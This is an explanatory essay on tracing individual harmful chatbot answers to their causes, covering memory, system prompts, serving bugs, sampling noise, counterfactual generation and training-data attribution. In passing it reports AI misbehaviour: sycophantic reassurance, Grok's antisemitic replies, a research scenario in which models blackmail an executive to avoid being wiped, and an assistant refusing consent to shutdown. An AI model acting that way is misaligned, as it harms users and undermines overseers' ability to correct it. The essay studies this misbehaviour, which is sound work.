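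In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, "although we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". Both can be true, because a factor can be decisive for a few people yet barely affect the average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory raises the chance of harmful reassurance from 4% to 40% for 5 users in every thousand and changes nothing for the other 995. The average rises from 4% to 4.18%. An A/B test would need almost 200,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Yet memory accounts for nine tenths of the affected users' new risk, so if one of them came to harm, it would be among the first things to examine. OpenAI didn't describe its cases or say how many there were, so its remark doesn't establish that memory works this way.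 But the example shows why finding no broad effect is a poor reason to leave memory out of an investigation.

### The system prompt and the chosen personality

A developer can change the behaviour of every copy of a model in minutes by editing the system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true, it answered by discussing attacks on white farmers (Arab News, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'*).

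xAI's explanation was that an employee had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company then reversed the change. The account is xAI's own, but the pattern supports it. The replies started suddenly and had apparently stopped spreading by Thursday. Golbeck also noticed that they made nearly identical points whatever the question, where a chatbot's answers normally vary.

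Training still contributed by teaching the model to follow system prompts and supplying whatever it knew about South Africa. But the off-topic replies appeared on Wednesday rather than Tuesday because of an edit to the system prompt. That edit applied to all Wednesday users, so it doesn't explain differences between them. A system prompt can explain such differences only when users have different prompts, as with ChatGPT's optional personalities, where the "Nerdy" prompt partly accounted for the extra mentions of goblins.

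A second Grok failure, in July 2025, shows how a shared prompt can affect users differently. The chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. If that explanation is right, a user in a friendly thread and a user in a hateful one would have received very different replies from the same weights and system prompt.

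### Retrieved material and tools

When a model can search the web, its answer also depends on what it finds there. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's description of another problem from that month. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI addressed both problems by changing the prompts, including adding an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. If a user had asked for the surname before the meme spread, the search would not have found it.

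Tools can also fail without anyone noticing. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's orders before giving advice. If a rate limit (a cap on how often it may query the database) blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice. Two customers could ask the same question a minute apart and one could get a good answer and the other a bad one. The transcript might not show why unless it recorded the failed lookup.

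### Safeguards that did or did not trigger

A harmful answer may never reach the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that classifiers, separate programs that label text, automatically block ChatGPT responses that go against its safety training. The blocks are stricter for minors and for people who haven't logged in. The model could therefore generate the same answer for two users, and only one of them would see it.

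OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. Such a classifier scores content and blocks anything above a threshold, so a small difference in wording can decide the outcome when the score is near that threshold. This could explain why one reply got through when a similar one didn't, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the reply.

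A safeguard that examines only one conversation can miss warning signs in another. OpenAI reported in 2026 that one chat may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, while a later chat contains a request that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. Before that, ChatGPT could give the request an ordinary answer regardless of what the person had said the day before.

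### Faults in serving the model

A model with sound weights can still give bad answers because of problems with the machines that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three bugs. It describes degraded quality, not injuries, but it is useful here because it reports how unevenly the problems were distributed.

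One bug sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers on 29 August, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, the peak was 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Users of the same model therefore faced very different risks depending on where they bought access and which day they used it.

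About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a small risk per request can affect this many people because it adds up over many requests. At 0.8% per request, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of being misrouted at least once. But the requests were not independent, because routing was "sticky". A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message, so some people were affected far more than others.

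Anthropic's other two bugs interfered with the choice of tokens. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in replies to English questions. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, could remove the most probable token from consideration. This fault depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In both cases, the bug changed the output distribution that training had produced, so studying Claude's rewards could not have explained errors like the Thai characters.

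### The user's situation and response

Whether a bad answer does harm depends heavily on who reads it. OpenAI gives the example of a person who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. A model that treats this as play and responds with curiosity could reinforce a dangerous belief. The same reply to a novelist working on a character would probably do no harm.

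In the lake example, too, circumstances outside the chatbot separated the injured woman from the 119 others who received harmful reassurance. Someone with an experienced friend at the shore had protection she may have lacked.

The user's condition can also shape the conversation. People in distress may talk for longer, reveal more information that a memory feature stores, and appeal more to emotion. These factors will tend to occur together in real logs, so an investigator who compares harmed users with unharmed ones can't easily tell which factors mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating users and changing one factor at a time, but they can't observe real-world harm that way.

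### When causes combine

Even if an investigator could isolate each factor, it might not have an effect of its own to report. Causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether another is present. A training change and a long conversation might each be nearly harmless alone and harmful together. With invented rates of harmful reassurance:

| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
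| Old version | 1% | 3% |
| New version | 2% | 12% |

A user who had a long conversation with the new version faced a rate of 12%, which is 11 points above the rate for a short conversation with the old one. If we introduce the new version first and then lengthen the conversation, training adds 1 point and length adds 10, so training's share of the increase is 9%. If we lengthen the conversation first, length adds 2 points and training adds 9, so training's share is 82%. Both calculations use the same four rates, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order.

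The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders, which gives training 5 points and length 6. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a total, but the 45% it assigns to training doesn't measure anything that happened in her conversation.

Here we can calculate the effect of removing either cause alone. With the old version, her rate would have been 3%, so the excess fraction for training is 75%. In a short conversation, it would have been 2%, so the excess fraction for length is 83%. These fractions add up to 158%, which is more than 100% because much of the excess requires both causes. That part disappears when either cause is removed, so both fractions include it.

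The table also shows how a pre-release test could miss the danger. A developer who tested only short conversations would see the rate of reassurance rise from 1% to 2%. If the new reward had multiplied the odds of reassurance by the same factor in long conversations, the rate there would have risen from 3% to about 6%. In the example the rate rose to 12%, which no test on short conversations could have predicted.

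Tang and colleagues' results include a rough real counterpart. Olmo3-7b-Instruct and Olmo3-7b-Think are small models from the same family that differ in their later training. On the stereotype questions, they collapsed at rates of 17% and 25% respectively within 5 turns, and 44% and 62% within 25, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 18. With 100 questions per model, chance could account for much of that growth. On the false-belief questions, the two models were almost level throughout.

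Anthropic's routing fault is a clearer case. The bug alone affected 0.8% of requests. The traffic change alone would presumably have affected none, since Anthropic calls it routine and the problem was where short requests were being sent. Together they affected 16% of requests in the peak hour. The share of that hour's damage attributed to the bug depends on the order in which the two changes are counted, ranging from a twentieth if the bug is counted first to all of it if the bug is counted second.

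Causes can also weaken each other. In the experiments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, and a long conversation in keeping with the user's persona raised it by about 1.7 points. With both, agreement rose by only 3.53 points, perhaps because the conversation separated the profile from the question or made the profile redundant. The conversation therefore increased agreement for users without a profile and reduced it for users with one. An investigator who knew only one of these effects could wrongly predict whether the conversation raised or lowered agreement for a particular user.

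## Can the one answer that was sampled be explained?

An investigator who has the same model and the complete input can hold the wording, memory, system prompt and conversation length fixed. In the lake example, the remaining variation comes mainly from the random draw, though rounding in the server's arithmetic can add a little.

### From a random number to a token

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value p.

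A simple way to sample from the remaining tokens is to lay them along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the token where a random number falls. Suppose a reply about the lake can open only with "Yes" (10%) or "No" (90%), and "Yes" takes up the line from 0 to 0.1. A random number of 0.07 then produces "Yes" and 0.55 produces "No". At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" shrinks to about 1% of the line, so the same 0.07 produces "No".

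The random numbers normally come from a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. "Chance" here therefore means a number that the software could have logged. Someone who knew the seed could explain that the reply opened with "Yes" because 0.07 came up, but that number has nothing to do with the ice or the user.

An early draw can matter far more than a late one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can change how the rest of the text turns out, and calls such tokens forking tokens. Suppose that one reply in ten opens with "Yes" and the rest open with "No", and that 90% of the "Yes" replies and one in 30 of the "No" replies give harmful reassurance. Overall, 12% of replies are still harmful (9% that open with "Yes" and 3% that open with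 "No"). But the injured woman's reply opened with "Yes", so her risk rose from 12% before the first token to 90% after it.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives real examples from school maths problems. In one, a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends", followed by a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. A version modified to have a weaker preference for common tokens wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The paper presents its examples as illustrations, not as a causal analysis. The modification also remained active after that point, so the change in that one token may not fully explain the correct answer.

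A model can be uncertain about which token comes next even when the choice makes no difference to the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's". To find the tokens that do matter, the paper substitutes alternatives and generates the rest of the answer several times from each.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, which means greedy decoding with no random draw, the same input often gives different answers.

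In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

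The cause is that computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a slightly different total can reverse the order of two tokens almost tied for first place.

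The order of addition depends on batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which varies with how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The lab rejects the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit.

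So one user's request can affect the wording of another user's answer. The experiment counted distinct texts regardless of meaning, so it doesn't show how often a change in wording turns a safe answer into a harmful one. It does show that replaying a request on a quiet test server could fail to reproduce an answer that appears only when the service is busy.

Consistent arithmetic is slower. In a test with a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. Even then, a different chip or software version may produce different numbers.

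### Replaying the conversation

An investigator can estimate how probable a harmful answer was for this user at this moment, even without reproducing the original answer exactly. In a method called resampling, she gives the model the logged conversation up to the point where the harmful answer began and has it answer many times with fresh random numbers. The share of harmful answers is her estimate.

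Suppose she replays the lake message 200 times and gets 24 harmful answers. The estimated rate is 12%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.12 × 0.88/200, about 2.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many replays. She should leave the original answer out of the count because she picked this conversation for its harmful answer.

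A person or program also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and small grading errors can distort the measured rate when harmful answers are rare. If a grader catches every harmful answer but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, a true rate of 2% will be measured as about 7%.

If 197 of the 200 replays had been harmful, the context would explain the output. Almost any seed would have led to much the same answer, so the investigator could look for the part of the input responsible. She could delete the memory profile, or one earlier message, and replay again. A fall in the share of harmful replays from 98% to 5% would show that the answer depended heavily on the deleted part.

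Only 2 of the 200 answers were harmful, so chance played a large part. Even if she had known everything about the model and the conversation, she would have expected a harmless answer. The context may still have contributed, because 1% is ten times a usual rate of 0.1%. At 1%, a developer that handled a million such conversations should expect about 10,000 harmful answers, but the context can't explain why this user got one of them.

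The transcript could still be genuine even if none of the replays is harmful. Zero harmful answers in 200 replays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. She would need about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in a thousand times.

In a long conversation, the result also depends on where the replay starts. The final answer may be harmful in 97% of replays that start just before it, because the model's earlier replies had already steered the conversation there. Those replies were also sampled at random, and a replay from ten messages earlier might end badly only 1% of the time. In that case, chance played a large part at an earlier stage. The effect of those earlier replies is harder to measure, because the model's replies will differ in the new run and someone has to simulate how the user would have responded to them.

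### Where the answer was decided

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An investigator can keep the first few sentences of that reasoning, generate the rest many times, and then repeat the process, keeping one more sentence each time. If the share of harmful endings jumps from 5% to 80% when she includes the twelfth sentence, that sentence largely determined the outcome. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) applies the same idea to problems such as mathematical proofs, completing the reasoning from each intermediate step and comparing the answers.

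In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method on a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model reads that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning from each of four models, all leading to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

Removing a sentence only once revealed little, because the model often wrote the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Someone who only read the reasoning would probably have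 thought the remark about survival gave the motive.

Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, since they examined the text, not the model's internal activity. But the result is a good reason to test a model's explanation for a harmful act before accepting it.

The method can also partly explain an ordinary decision. The researchers asked another model whether to interview a job applicant, using eight prompts on which its answers varied. It said yes 46.3% of the time on average, so the same applicant could succeed or fail by chance. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified were among those that pushed the decision most strongly towards no. If the model wrote such a sentence before rejecting an applicant, the sentence would partly explain the rejection, although whether the model wrote it was also partly a matter of chance.

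Sometimes there is no single sentence where the reasoning went wrong. In another experiment, the researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took 40 cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, as small biases accumulated.

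She also can't rely on inserting a sentence of her own to see whether it would have prevented the harm. Warnings written by people barely changed the rate of blackmail, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. The main obstacle to this kind of analysis is the number of runs it requires. Studying one answer with 60 sentences of reasoning takes 6,000 runs, at 100 continuations per sentence.

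### Keeping the luck and changing the prompt

Replaying a conversation without the memory profile shows how often the model gives a harmful answer without it. It doesn't show whether this particular answer would have been harmful, because each replay uses new random numbers. Answering that question requires changing the prompt or the model while keeping the original random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, call the first kind of question interventional and the second counterfactual, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

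Their method treats the draw as a contest. At each position, every token t gets a score

log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is its probability and u(t) is random noise, drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution. (A computer can produce such a value as −log(−log v), where v is a random number between 0 and 1.) The token with the highest score wins. With this kind of noise, each token wins with a probability of exactly p(t), so the contest produces the same output distribution as ordinary sampling. This is the Gumbel-max model.

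Suppose that token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and that the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The scores are −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 for A and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 for B, so the model outputs A. Now suppose a different prompt had made the tokens equally probable. With the same noise, A would have scored −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 and B −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19, so the model would have output B. If the prompt had instead raised A's probability to 0.7, the model would still have output A.

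When nobody recorded the noise, an investigator can sample values that fit the text. For each position, she draws the winning token's total score from a Gumbel distribution, then draws every other token's score from its own distribution, cut off above the winner's score. She subtracts log p(t) from each total to get the noise. She then changes the prompt or the weights and generates the text again, using the recovered noise at each position and fresh noise past the end of the original.

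Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the result is a probability and not a single answer. In the example, 60% of draws produce A under the first prompt and 50% do under the second, and every draw that produces A under the second also produces it under the first. So if A appeared under the first prompt, the probability that it would also have appeared under the second is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

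Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, stored the state of the random number generator at each token so they could reuse the original noise instead of inferring it. In one test, a model had written a story in which a Captain Lyra finds treasure and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but the change of name still altered the ending. Maeve wished for her lost love, and the story ended happily.

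Researchers can also change the model while keeping the random draws fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues took sentences from a base Llama model and regenerated them this way with the version further trained to follow instructions. A sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player. The injured woman might ask a similar question about what the old version would have told her with the same random draws.

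### When the noise model decides the answer

Different sampling methods can produce identical probabilities but give different answers to that kind of question. Suppose that a reply about the ice opened with "Probably", and the investigator wants to know whether it would have done so without the user's memory profile. The probabilities, again invented, are:

| First token | With the profile | Without it |
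|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Probably | 30% | 30% |
| No | 40% | 60% |

If the sampler used a random number on a line, whether the reply would have opened the same way without the profile depends on the order of the tokens. With the order Yes, Probably, No, the original number fell between 0.3 and 0.6. Without the profile, "Probably" runs from 0.1 to 0.4, so the chance of the same opening is one in three. With the order Yes, No, Probably, the word occupies the top 30% of the line in both cases, so the opening would certainly have been the same. The Gumbel-max model gives about 83%. Replays can't show which figure is right, however many are run, because all three methods produce exactly the percentages in the table, and those percentages alone only put bounds on the chance.

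The case for Gumbel-max is that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order of tokens and tends to preserve the original token. It switches to another token only if the change made that token relatively more probable. Ravfogel and colleagues also show that, with more than two options, Gumbel noise is the only choice that fits a classic theory of decision-making, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. But they acknowledge that the main reason to adopt this theory is precedent, and that other methods also tend to preserve the original token.

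A better reply is to find out how the system actually sampled. If the operator logged the seed and kept the sampler's code, the investigator can run the noise model that produced the answer instead of having to choose one, which removes much of the ambiguity. The result may still be unsatisfying, because whether the user would have received the same answer could depend on the order in which someone numbered the vocabulary.

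If the investigator restarts generation halfway through an answer using the original seed, the random number generator begins its sequence again and supplies the wrong numbers. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the generator's state at every token.

Even with the right noise, it may be better to compare what replies mean than to match their tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. Reusing the noise to find out what the model would have done if it had met a lion makes option 2 more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal. The paper suggests classifying the action by its meaning, here as cautious or courageous, and carrying that category over instead of the option number. For the lake, this would mean asking whether the reply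 would still have been reassuring, not whether it would still have begun with "Probably". The investigator then has to choose the categories, and the result may depend on that choice.

### What someone must have recorded

These methods need different records, and for most of them a transcript of the conversation is not enough.

| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often the same conversation leads to harm | The exact weights, the complete input and the sampling settings |
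| Find where in the answer the outcome was decided | All of these, plus the full output, including any hidden reasoning |
| Compare with an earlier version of the model | The earlier weights as well |
| Reproduce the answer, or change the input and keep the luck | The sampler's code and the generator's state at each token as well, on a system whose arithmetic is repeatable |

The complete input includes everything the user didn't see, such as the system prompt, the memory profile, retrieved pages and tool results. The operator should store it as tokens, because the same text can sometimes be tokenized in more than one way. The sampling settings include temperature and any top-k or top-p limit. The operator should also record the chip type and software version, and keep any classifier decision that affected what the user saw.

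The randomness takes little space to store if the generator's state is saved instead of the noise itself. With the software that Chatzi and colleagues used, the state is 16 whole numbers per token, or 16,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Storing the noise for the same answer would take 100 million numbers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The weights and the hidden parts of the input are harder for an outsider to get, regardless of the rules on keeping logs. If the injured woman has only a screenshot, she can send the same message to the current version of the chatbot, but the company may have changed the weights or the system prompt since she went out on the ice.

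## Can a single output be traced back to its training?

An investigator who replays a conversation takes the model's weights as given. With training-data attribution, she instead tries to trace one answer back to the training examples that made it probable. This method is the strongest technical challenge to the claim that training explains only tendencies, because it can be applied to a single reply.

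### What an influence function measures

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without some of the examples and see how the probability of the answer changes. That usually takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Suppose we give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves, and at the new minimum the gradients must again cancel out:

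gradient of the average loss + ε × ∇L(z) = 0

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast that loss changes with each of the model's weights. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε gives the rate at which the best weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The same example moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

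The last step turns a change in the weights into a change in the answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used log p(y|x), the log-probability of answer y to input x. The influence of z on it is

−∇log p(y|x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the influence by −1/N therefore predicts how much the log-probability of this answer would change without z. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of their individual predictions.

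Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only one weight and gives the one-word answer "Yes" to the lake question 12% of the time. One group of training examples consists of cheerful replies about outdoor plans. The sum of their gradients, divided by N, is −0.8. If the average loss has a curvature of 4, removing the group changes the weight by −0.8/4 = −0.2. If log p("Yes") rises by 1.44 for each unit of weight, this change lowers log p("Yes") by 0.288, which multiplies the probability by exp(−0.288), or about 0.75, and reduces it from 12% to 9%. With a curvature of 8, the loss on the other examples would rise more steeply as the weight moved, so the weight would move half as far and the probability would fall only to about 10.4%.

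### From all conversations to this one

An investigator can apply the formula to any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. Applying it to the average rate of harmful reassurance over all the chatbot's conversations explains a broad tendency. She can then narrow it to questions about ice, or further to the injured woman's message with its exact system prompt and memory profile. The cheerful replies might account for a tenth of a percentage point of the rate across all conversations, one point for questions about ice and three points for this message.

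This partly supports the view that training explains individual incidents. If the estimate is right, those examples explain why this conversation carried a 12% risk rather than 9%, which no average over users could establish. But they still explain only a probability. To explain why she got "Yes" when most people who sent the same message got "No", the investigator would also have to account for the random draw, for instance by running the Gumbel-max method on a model trained without those examples.

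For a longer reply, log p(y|x) is the log probability of one exact wording. Training examples in a chatty style could make that wording more probable without making reassurance more probable. It would be better to take the derivative of the total probability of all reassuring replies, which the investigator would have to estimate from many samples.

### Early results on large models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one answer they studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared wording with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little related meaning. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a lonely ship's computer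 called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man near death in a desert. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so no single passage accounted for the answer.

Three limitations weaken these results as evidence about individual incidents. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the answer, but Grosse and colleagues computed the influences on pretrained models, which leaves out the human feedback that incentive explanations usually cite. They also searched only part of the training data. Finally, they checked their estimates against a mathematical approximation of retraining, which describes small changes around the finished weights and may not closely match real training.

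A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

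### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can test an attribution method by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model each time, and comparing the changes in output that the method predicted with the actual changes. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the changes in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance.

By this test, the best recent method is very accurate under the right conditions. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the exact derivative of the output by working back through every update of the training run, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data with random 1% subsets removed, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

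But fine-tuning is only the last part of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to small models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers kept the scores finite, but the correlation with retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for the larger model, which had 152 million parameters. So we can't use an accurate score for a short stretch of training to identify which examples mattered over the whole run.

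Even checking an estimate of a training example's influence takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of leaving out each of just 50 examples, using 50 random seeds to average out noise. This took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. Nobody could do this for a commercial chatbot, so an investigator would have to rely on estimates that no one has tested at that scale.

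### The model she used and the average model

Training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a seed, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that the same data with a different seed can give widely different results. Most attribution methods therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave, on average over seeds, if the developer changed the data.

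An incident involves one particular model, though. Suppose that removing the cheerful replies lowers the probability of "Yes" from 12% to 9% on average over many training runs. In a rerun with the deployed model's own seed, the probability might stay at 12% because other examples happened to have the same effect. The average would help a developer choose data for the next model, but it wouldn't establish whether removing those replies would have changed the probability in the model the injured woman was talking to.

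Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose "single-model" attribution, which holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed so that only the choice of examples varies. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead predict the distribution of outputs across training runs. They point out that an example can change this distribution drastically without changing its average.

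Lee and colleagues found that their rankings of individual blocks of training text predicted the effect of removing those blocks within one run. But rankings of the same blocks from runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole families of data held across runs. For instance, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, which probably explains some of the difference. It seems much easier to establish that a kind of data mattered than that a particular document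 did.

### Which stage was responsible?

An investigator may only need to know whether pretraining, fine-tuning or a later update made the harmful answer likely, rather than which documents did. *Accountability Attribution* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the difference between the final model and the model that would have resulted if the developer had skipped that stage's updates and carried out all the others. It estimates this difference without retraining, by calculating how each update's change would have carried through the later ones.

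The estimate for a training stage is the sum of the estimates for its steps, so it can be wrong when updates interact. It also assumes that later training data would stay the same if the stage were skipped. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it is trained on, so skipping an earlier stage would change those answers.

If the developer saved a copy of the model after each stage, the investigator can run the logged conversation on every copy. This shows when the harmful answer became more probable, although a later stage may have strengthened or undone the effect of an earlier one.

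Researchers who compared saved copies to find the source of sycophancy disagree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, preference training raised the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from 12% to 32%. On the most similar of Yang and colleagues' tests, the score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

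Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and challenged the model once. Blank and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence for their own test, because they retrained the model. In part of the preference data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. Training on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels swapped gave 0.6%. Both groups found that sycophancy under pushback fell during preference training in another model, Tülu 3. Which training stage matters evidently depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy, so a general finding about where sycophancy comes from is a poor substitute for running the injured woman's conversation on each copy.

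### Matching text

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for passages that resemble an output. OLMoTrace, for example, looks for word-for-word matches in the training data of the OLMo models. Lee and colleagues call this kind of text matching corroborative and distinguish it from attribution that estimates what would have happened without the data.

Suppose the investigator finds a forum post claiming that four inches of ice will hold anyone, and the chatbot's reply contains nearly the same sentence. The model may have learned the claim from thousands of other pages, and then removing this post would change nothing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundancy makes even proper attribution methods less accurate. A long, distinctive passage copied exactly is better evidence, since the model could hardly have produced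 it without seeing it somewhere, but the training data may still contain several copies.

Training documents can also contribute to a behaviour that none of them shows. Blank and colleagues searched the OLMo 3 preference data and found no example of the sycophantic behaviour they were studying. A user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations (0.004% of the data), and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). Yet training on these pairs more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

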